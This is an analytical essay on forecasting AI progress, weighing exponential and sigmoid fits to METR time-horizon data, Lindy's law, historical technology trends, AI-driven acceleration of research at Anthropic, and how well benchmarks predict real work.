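Changing the tasks also changed the trend. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It considers the new set better, but it had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so someone else could have made equally reasonable choices and found a somewhat different rate. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

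By November the best public models had reached a horizon of about 27 hours on the new tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of only about seven hours.

### An exponential or a sigmoid

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that explains its method, gives two reasons for not fitting a sigmoid. The horizons show no sign of slowing down, and when researchers have data only from the early part of a sigmoid, tiny changes in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. The formula for the curve shows why:

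h(t) = K / (1 + e<sup>−r(t − t₀)</sup>)

K is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly the exponential Ke<sup>r(t − t₀)</sup>. If that exponential doubles every seven months, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point 23 months later leaves the early values nearly unchanged, so we can't determine the ceiling from early data.

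It is also hard to notice when a sigmoid starts to level off. Its percentage growth rate is r(1 − h/K), where r is the initial rate, h is the horizon and K is the ceiling, so when the horizon is a tenth of its ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%. METR's estimate of the doubling time in March 2025 was uncertain by about 19% either way, enough to hide a slowdown of that size. The data then fitted an endless exponential, but they would also have fitted a sigmoid with a ceiling of 10 or 20 hours.

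Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, went further and argued that growth might already be levelling off. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a sigmoid put it far in the future. The average squared error was 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential.

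Much of this difference comes from how they measured errors. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the true horizon counts equally for an early model and a recent one. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid minimises errors in the horizon itself, so even a large percentage error hardly counts for an early model, whose horizon was short.

For example, one sigmoid has the same inflection date, a ceiling of 200 minutes, and a value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that matches METR's revised estimate of 56 minutes. It comes within nine minutes of the 173 minutes METR measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the original GPT-4 of March 2023, it gives about six seconds, but METR measured more than five minutes. That value is too low by a factor of roughly 50, yet its error adds less than a tenth as much to the sum of squares as the error for o3, where the curve gives 77 minutes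 and METR measured 94. On a logarithmic scale, the error for GPT-4 would be about 20 times the error for o3 even before squaring.

Neither scale is correct in itself. Someone who wants to predict the next model may reasonably care most about recent ones, and someone who believes in a steady doubling will want all the doublings to count. But the choice of scale largely determines whether the early models count as evidence. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with METR's exponential is unfair because the two curves minimise different errors. They also acknowledge testing every curve on the data they used to fit it, which favours curves with more parameters.

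### Two technologies in one curve

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why growth might look exponential and still be about to stop. They separated the base abilities that models acquire from more data and larger size from the ability to reason, which developers improve by training models to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In their model, a horizon at release date d is

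h(d) = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where b is a sigmoid for base abilities, r is a sigmoid for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, r is set to zero. Because the components multiply, rapid progress in reasoning can make up for slowing progress in base abilities.

A simplified model multiplies together k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. The product provably grows exponentially at first, slows as one component after another levels off, and finally approaches a ceiling. Anyone who projects the early exponential trend forward is therefore assuming that new components will keep arriving.

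When Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component model to METR's data, the inflection for base abilities fell on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Replacing both sigmoids with exponentials raised the average squared error from 204 to 2,875. Because they fitted both versions by the same method, this comparison is fairer than the one with METR's line, but it still shows only which version described the existing data better.

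Their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They did show this fragility, because data from the same 15 models fitted both a curve that rises without limit and curves that soon flatten. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly found that four kinds of trend fitted METR's newer data about equally well. Models should reach a horizon of 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 if the logarithm of the horizon grows linearly, or between July 2028 and March 2032 if it grows quadratically.

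### What later models showed

A forecaster can test the rival curves on models left out of the fits. Ge and colleagues gave no figure for the ceiling of their simple sigmoid, but a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Their curve's inflection falls around June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour and three quarters, so the ceiling should be between three and four hours.

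METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its list on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned at the same time that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon in November was 27 hours. METR's change of tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by about half, but a correction of that size is too small to explain the gap between a ceiling of three or four hours and a horizon of 27.

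The two-component model did better, since it predicted growth until mid-2026. But so far its forecast had matched METR's seven-month exponential, and both were too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5, doubling every seven months gives five to ten hours by July 2026, depending on the starting model and the set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed that range five months earlier. The new results therefore count against both the predicted plateau and the original exponential.

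Ge and colleagues said progress would level off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Someone could now defend their model by saying that such a breakthrough occurred. The defence may be correct, but a forecast that allows for unspecified breakthroughs is compatible with almost any outcome. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how they would recognise one without looking at the horizons.

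### Epoch AI's test of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) systematically tested curves on later data, using four measures of ability. One was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and another was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI built the other two for this study, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

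It fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. Others bent upwards by varying amounts, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. METR's horizons were already expressed as logarithms, so a straight line meant exponential growth, and an exponential curve meant that the doubling time kept shrinking.

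The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated. They had chosen errors over the following six months as their main criterion. Because this test is out-of-sample, a close fit to the earlier data does not in itself improve a curve's score.

On three measures, including METR's, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

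The single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. They are strong evidence of acceleration in those subjects, but not in AI generally.

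This is better evidence than a close fit to old data, though the test was less independent than it looks. Epoch AI hid the later scores when fitting each curve, but its researchers chose the eight curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had arrived and that scores had risen quickly. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models. The study can show that growth sped up, but because none of the eight curves approaches a ceiling, it did not test the sigmoids that Ge and colleagues proposed.

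The pair of lines leaves open whether growth will be steeper after a later jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, notes that recent results from public models alone could reflect a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the earlier rate of progress. Adding models that Anthropic had not released made a lasting increase in the rate more plausible. METR estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to three times. People who could see only the public models had less evidence to distinguish a jump from a steeper line.

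### From 27 hours to a work-year

How much the choice of pattern matters depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. Suppose someone wants to know when AI models will reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, on software tasks like METR's. Starting from 27 hours, they need

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings

The time this takes is 6.2 multiplied by the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Time needed | Date, counting from November 2026 |
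|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, estimated in January 2026 | 18 months | Spring 2028 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 22 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, estimated in January 2026 | 27 months | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 43 months | Summer 2030 |

Reaching the target takes more than twice as long at the slowest rate in the table as at the fastest, although all four rates come from METR's data. The difference is smaller in absolute terms for nearer targets. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Getting there from 27 hours now requires 2.6 doublings, which would take about nine months at the recent rate and 18 at the old one. Both rates give a date before late 2028.

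Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the rate. If the true horizon in November 2026 was half the measured one, the forecast date is one doubling time later, which is 3.6 months at the recent rate and seven at the old rate. Requiring greater reliability makes a larger difference. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours would come about eight months after the 50% one at the recent rate, and 16 months at the old rate.

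These calculations all assume that the doubling time stays constant. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, models reach 2,000 hours in about 17 months. If each is 10% longer instead, they take about 29 months. If horizons follow a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, models never reach 2,000, even if the curve is indistinguishable from an exponential today. If horizons rise linearly, at their average rate between March 2025 and November 2026, models take about 126 years. METR has good grounds for rejecting the linear trend, which fitted the earlier horizons much worse than an exponential did, but the horizons measured so far provide no comparable grounds for rejecting a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

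## How long a trend can be expected to continue

The forecast that AI models will reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours in 2028 assumes that horizons keep doubling until then. The simplest way to judge how long a trend will last is to look at how long it has already lasted, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Forecasters can often do better by checking how similar trends turned out, and better still by finding out what drives the trend.

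### Judging a trend by its age

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. He had no reason to think he had come at a special moment in the wall's history, so he estimated a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of its existence. If he had, the wall would stand for another third of its age to three times its age, or about 2.7 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later, and Gott published his argument in 1993.

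Suppose, more generally, that a process lasts for a total time T and someone comes across it at age t. If they are equally likely to arrive at any moment, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The process lasts at least another s if T is at least t + s, which means that the fraction is at most t/(t + s). Therefore

P(the process lasts at least another s) = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a process has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted so far. This is Lindy's law, named after a New York restaurant where comedians talked about how long shows would run. The law holds only for the median remaining time, though people often state it as a claim about the average. The average is infinite under this formula, because the probability falls too slowly as durations get longer.

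The blogger Scott Alexander applied the law to AI in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. His first example is a geyser with a sign giving the time since it last erupted. If the sign reads ten minutes, an eruption within the next hour is likely (86% by the formula). If it reads 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million. Alexander then dates the current period of AI progress from 2019. After seven years, the chance that the trend lasts at least two more is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to seven years without an end, gives almost the same chance of two more, 8/10.

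It is reasonable to assume that the walker reaches the geyser at a random moment, because the walker's arrival has nothing to do with the eruptions. The same assumption doesn't work for a wedding guest, who would have to conclude an hour after the ceremony that the marriage had an even chance of ending within the next hour. AI forecasters don't arrive at random either, since many of them took up the question because progress had become so fast. Suppose the number of people asking how long the trend will last doubles every year until it ends. More than half of them will ask during its final year. People who assume that they are random members of this group, rather than that the present is a random moment, should expect the trend to end within a year.

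The formula also relies on an unstated prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's rule for predicting a total from one value gives exactly Gott's formula if the prior probability of a total T is proportional to 1/T. This prior makes a total between 1 and 10 years as probable as one between 10 and 100 years. That is reasonable for someone who has no idea of the scale, but few people know so little about something they want to forecast.

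The result also depends on when the trend began. Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary date, and other choices change the answer a great deal:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| First AI research, 1956 | 70 years | 3% |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition program that made neural networks popular, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
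| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 20 months | 55% |

Alexander says the relevant period is the time since the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI found that progress became steeper with reasoning models, so by his standard the last row is more appropriate than the third. But a change of shape isn't necessarily a slowdown, and the previous one was an acceleration. Lindy's law is a fair answer to people who think a trend must be about to end because it has lasted a long time, but it doesn't support a figure as exact as 22%.

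### The record of other technologies

Forecasters who know that a trend involves a technology can use the history of other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a simple forecasting method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. They repeatedly used six years of data to forecast the costs of later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs, making 6,391 out-of-sample tests that reached up to 20 years ahead.

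Their method treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + μ + n<sub>t</sub>

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and n<sub>t</sub> is a random shock. Suppose a product's cost usually falls by 10% a year, but a shortage of materials keeps it level this year. A forecaster who has fitted a straight line expects the cost to return to that line. A forecaster who uses a random walk treats the shock as permanent and expects the usual 10% falls to resume from this year's cost. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk predicted better on average, especially over short periods.

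Forecasts go wrong both because new shocks accumulate and because a few years of data give only a rough estimate of μ. For a forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly changes, the formula is

expected (error/K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The shocks contribute τ and the misjudged rate contributes τ²/m, which dominates in the long run. The typical errors, as multiples of K, are:

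| Years ahead | From 6 years of data | From 17 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because shocks in the same direction tended to follow each other. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by adding one parameter, fitted to the errors. The corrected formula matched the errors well for forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few technologies had records long enough to test this. For solar panels, whose cost had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, the method gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013.

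If AI ability behaves like these costs, seven yearly changes are enough to make a useful forecast two years ahead but not ten. The typical error at ten years is about three times as large, and more than half of the squared error comes from not knowing the rate of improvement. AI may also be harder to predict than most of the 53 technologies, because the ones that improved faster had larger shocks.

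The way Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies probably makes extrapolation look safer than it is. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster can't screen technologies this way, because the later years haven't happened yet. If a product's cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten, the product would be dropped and the bad forecasts about it would not be counted. Products that companies abandon after a few years also seldom leave long price records. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half the technologies at random made little difference, but that test can't detect a bias shared by the whole sample. The bias may still be modest, because some of the 13, such as crude oil, had no trend to break, and the measured errors include breaks in several of the remaining 53.

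### Sudden jumps

Trends can also break because progress suddenly becomes much faster. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, examined 38 technological trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). In 12 of them, or 32%, it found at least one advance that clearly departed from the past trend and was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers mostly chose trends where they expected to find such jumps, so they treat this figure as a loose upper bound. Many of the trends also cover centuries, so the chance of a jump in any one decade is much smaller.

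Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses the different explanations for the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, because they used a newly discovered source of energy. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aircraft speed had been rising gradually for years, but it didn't affect the transatlantic record until aircraft could fly far enough to cross the ocean. Someone who had followed the speed and range of aircraft separately could have predicted this jump.

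Whether a development counts as a jump depends on the trend people expected. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the sizes of British warships had closely followed a hyperbola, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. The accelerating trend stopped instead, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

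AI Impacts found no jump in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and none in image recognition when AlexNet appeared. The chess evidence is stronger, because researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare with AlexNet's. Both cases suggest that AI can change a great deal without a sudden jump in measured performance, but two narrow skills are weak evidence about AI in general.

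### Plateaus that came late, and one that came early

Experts have repeatedly predicted that a trend would level off when it didn't. Alexander's examples in Astral Codex Ten include the United Nations, which kept forecasting that falling birth rates would soon flatten in countries where they kept falling. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* kept forecasting that growth in new solar power would stall, but the growth continued year after year. Alexander also cites Ge and colleagues, who projected a plateau in METR's time horizons that later models soon passed.

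Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Solar power is also an example of the opposite mistake. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation had solar energy meeting 20% of energy consumption by 2027, whereas an International Energy Agency scenario had solar panels producing 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy consumption, so the extrapolation was much too optimistic, although the agency was too cautious.

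A trend's age can be a poor guide to how much longer it will last. By 1976, airspeed records had been rising for 73 years, so Lindy's law gave only a 12% chance that the rise would end within the next decade. But that year's record of about 3,500 km/h still stands. Alexander suggests that an engineer could have worked out how fast existing engines could go, and that an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for a better kind.

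### What drives AI progress

Someone who knows the causes of a trend can look for limits that haven't yet affected it. By Lindy's law, a candle that has burned for an hour has an even chance of burning for another hour, but anyone who can see how much wax is left can make a far better prediction. Similarly, epidemiologists can tell when an epidemic must slow down if they know how many people can still catch the disease. These examples show the practical value of Norton's view that facts about a subject justify the inductions made within it.

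*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, singles out three inputs with real predictive value for AI: the supply of computing power, investment, and scaling laws. Scaling laws are empirical formulas for how a model's performance improves with more computing power and data.

How much computing power a developer can use depends on its price and the developer's budget. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years. If the cost of computing still fell that fast, a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 1.65 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Faster growth would require a larger budget. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies,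 excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

Much of the apparent acceleration in these figures comes from combining two companies. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster, even if neither company's growth rate rises. The size of the world economy also limits this growth. If the companies together earn $100 billion a year, eightfold annual growth would take their revenue past world output, about $120 trillion, in less than four years. With 3.2-fold growth, it would take about six. These calculations don't show when growth in spending will slow, but it can't continue at the recent rate for as long as Lindy's law would allow.

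Limits on data are harder to estimate. Alexander notes that researchers have kept finding new ways to generate training data whenever the supply seemed about to run out, and that nobody knows how long they can continue. The supply also varies by subject. Computers can create endless problems in mathematics and programming and check the answers automatically, but they can't do this for business strategy, where it may take years to tell whether an answer is good. Progress could therefore slow in one subject while it continues in another.

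Better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power and data, but nobody can know how many are left to discover. Researchers also don't fully understand why scaling laws hold, so they can't be sure where they stop holding. The pace of discovery depends partly on how much research developers do, and they now use AI for much of it.

### AI's contribution to AI research

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon studies, examined this effect inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its researchers saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, but this estimate applies only to well-defined tasks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval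 of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects only one way of analysing the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, which matters for forecasting AI as a whole. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also doubted its own estimate because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

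METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this share very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means it would have risen only about 1.2-fold without the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

Some employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the amount of code each engineer produced, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Coding is only part of research, so if it takes up half of a project and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

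Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that explaining the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence it can't see.

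METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its researchers changed their minds several times as they received more information, and they had little confidence in their final view. By Lindy's law, an acceleration that began a year ago has an even chance of lasting another year. METR's findings justify somewhat better odds, but not confidence about the years after.

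### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating. That depends on how quickly research becomes harder. Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research 20% faster, but the next doubling requires 50% more research than the last. If nothing else changes, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down even though AI is helping. In this example, progress would accelerate only if each doubling made research more than 50% faster.

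Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, argues that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress, but not an explosive acceleration, unless researchers make a major conceptual breakthrough. He points out that in the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models achieved an 80% success rate without human help only on research tasks that take people about 15 minutes. The models did no better in July than in the earlier months. Benchmark scores had suggested that one of the company's models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about four hours. Anthropic reported that AI took part in or led more than 90% of its research tasks but completed none of them entirely alone.

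These figures are good evidence that AI could not yet do AI research by itself. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, because AI can speed up research without doing it alone. METR's interviews suggested that most of the speedup at Anthropic came from AI helping human researchers. Naam concedes that the tasks at OpenAI differ from those in the benchmarks, and that forecasters, possibly including him, have repeatedly underestimated AI.

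METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is consistent with Naam's view. In the example above, the doublings would still be getting slower even if AI had already doubled the speed of research. The two assessments differ over diminishing returns, of which METR saw no strong sign. If Naam is right, the pace at Anthropic should settle at a higher level unless the company adds staff or computing power more quickly, whereas if the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, the pace should keep rising without such additions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's researchers seem to have been surprised by how far the pace had already risen, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

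### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Karl Popper thought that forecasts like these face a limit that better data can't remove. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, and that no scientific method can predict this growth because people cannot know today what they will discover tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

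The argument is sound for the content of a discovery, since anyone who could state next year's best training algorithm in full would already have discovered it. But a forecaster can predict how fast a technology will improve without knowing which discoveries will improve it. Farmer and Lafond's method used only past costs and still gave realistic error margins for dozens of technologies. Popper himself allowed for some predictions about society, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

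Popper's argument is stronger against forecasts that depend on a particular discovery, including forecasts of a plateau. For example, superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance at low temperatures, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Grace recounts that researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature in 1986 and another that did so above 90 kelvin the next year, and that by 1988 they had reached about 125 kelvin. Physicists were wrong even though they had a well-supported theory of the limit, which no one has for AI. Someone who claims that current methods can't lead to advanced AI may be right about those methods, but needs a further argument to show that researchers won't find better ones in time.

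### A world under deliberate control

Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, argue that induction will become less useful, because technology lets intelligent beings affect more and more of the universe, and whatever they can affect is harder to predict than what they can't. Their example is Halley's Comet. In 1945 astronomers could confidently forecast its approach to the Sun in 1986, because nobody would be able to move it. Today's astronomers have better instruments, but Ćirković and Walker think we should be less confident about its return in 2061, since by then many countries and companies may be able to change its course.

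The first premise is plausible, but the second is too general. Ćirković and Walker support it with social science's poor record of prediction, including Karl Marx's failed prediction that capitalism would collapse. Yet people often use control to make things more predictable. A heated room stays closer to 20 °C than the air outside, and a civilisation that could divert Halley's Comet could also keep it on schedule. Control reduces predictability mainly when several people want different things, or when forecasters don't know what the people in control intend.

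Forecasts can help a technological trend continue or help end it. For decades, chip makers used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a target in their joint plans, which helped keep it true. AI developers can likewise extend a trend by spending enough to meet investors' expectations, but they and governments can also decide to end it. While METR was still examining Anthropic's data, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. We cannot tell from the record of past models whether companies will slow down, and forecasts of rapid progress may affect their decision.

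## Inferring from tested cases to untested ones

Induction can fail even if nothing changes over time, because the observed cases may differ from the ones people care about. Suppose every child in a school can swim 50 metres in a heated pool. Some of them might still drown in a cold sea with their clothes on, even though neither the children nor the sea has changed since the test. Testing more children in the pool wouldn't reveal this. The pool results give a sound probability for the sea only if swims in the two places are exchangeable, and they aren't, because cold water and clothes make swimming harder.

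Forecasters make the same kind of inference when they use AI benchmark results to predict performance on real work, or a record without disasters to predict future safety. Even if a trend continues exactly as they predicted, they can still be wrong about the cases that matter.

### From benchmarks to work

A model with a 27-hour time horizon completes about half of METR's tasks of that length, but it might not be able to do half of the 27-hour jobs in an office. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes five differences that METR's researchers listed between their tasks and real ones. A computer has to score every task, so the goals are definite and models seldom have to judge what is worth doing. Models don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. They rarely need to use a limited resource efficiently, and their surroundings mostly stay the same until they act. Few tasks penalize a single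 mistake.

The last difference alone could have a large effect. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the model can notice and correct its errors, it will nearly always finish. If any error ruins the job, as deleting the only copy of a customer database might, the model will succeed about 37% of the time.

METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work difficult. In the March 2025 results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main finding. He is right that the messier tasks were a better guide to what those models could do at work. But Kwa and colleagues also reported that success rates had risen at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, which matters more for a forecast.

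Automatic scoring can also give credit for work that people would reject. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has models fix problems in real open-source software and counts a fix as a success if the software then passes certain tests. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing fixes it examined. Models might do better with feedback, but the benchmark score alone exaggerates how much usable work they produce.

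Witkin's other objections concern how METR built its benchmark. Of the 170 original tasks, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of the tasks in that collection have public solutions. Models may have memorised some of these solutions in training, which would not be possible for a company's own unsolved problems. Witkin also criticises the human timings for the HCAST tasks. They come from 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, mostly by people in the professional network of METR's staff. METR paid these people by the hour, which Witkin thinks gave them a reason to work slowly.

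But the payment scheme also rewarded speed. Whoever finished a task fastest received a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. On a two-hour task at $75 an hour, a person who dawdled for an extra hour would earn $75 more but might lose a $150 bonus. Other features of the method make the horizons too short. For example, METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Witkin gives good reasons to distrust the exact horizons, but they don't justify his conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing.

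### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added some of the missing kinds of work by including tasks that computers can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful.

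METR nevertheless rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that none of the tests was useful, but by either assessment the best models were at most barely good enough at something METR's staff do routinely.

The two ratings show that the models have improved, but not how quickly, because METR's grades don't measure how far apart the two levels are. Nobody can therefore extrapolate the improvement as they would a time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

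The way models are trained is also a reason to expect slower progress on such tasks. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is much harder when a computer can't check the answers, so limiting a benchmark to automatically scored tasks selects the ones that are easiest to train for. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

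### Tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI agents succeed at their own staff's tasks. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares these data with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. He bases the predictions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a gain of about five points on it has gone with a doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. The table also shows what his ratios imply:

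| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time | About 16 minutes | About 9 minutes |
| Ratio of predicted horizon to real one | 33 | 41 |
| Predicted horizon | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |
| Doublings needed to close the gap | 5.0 | 5.4 |

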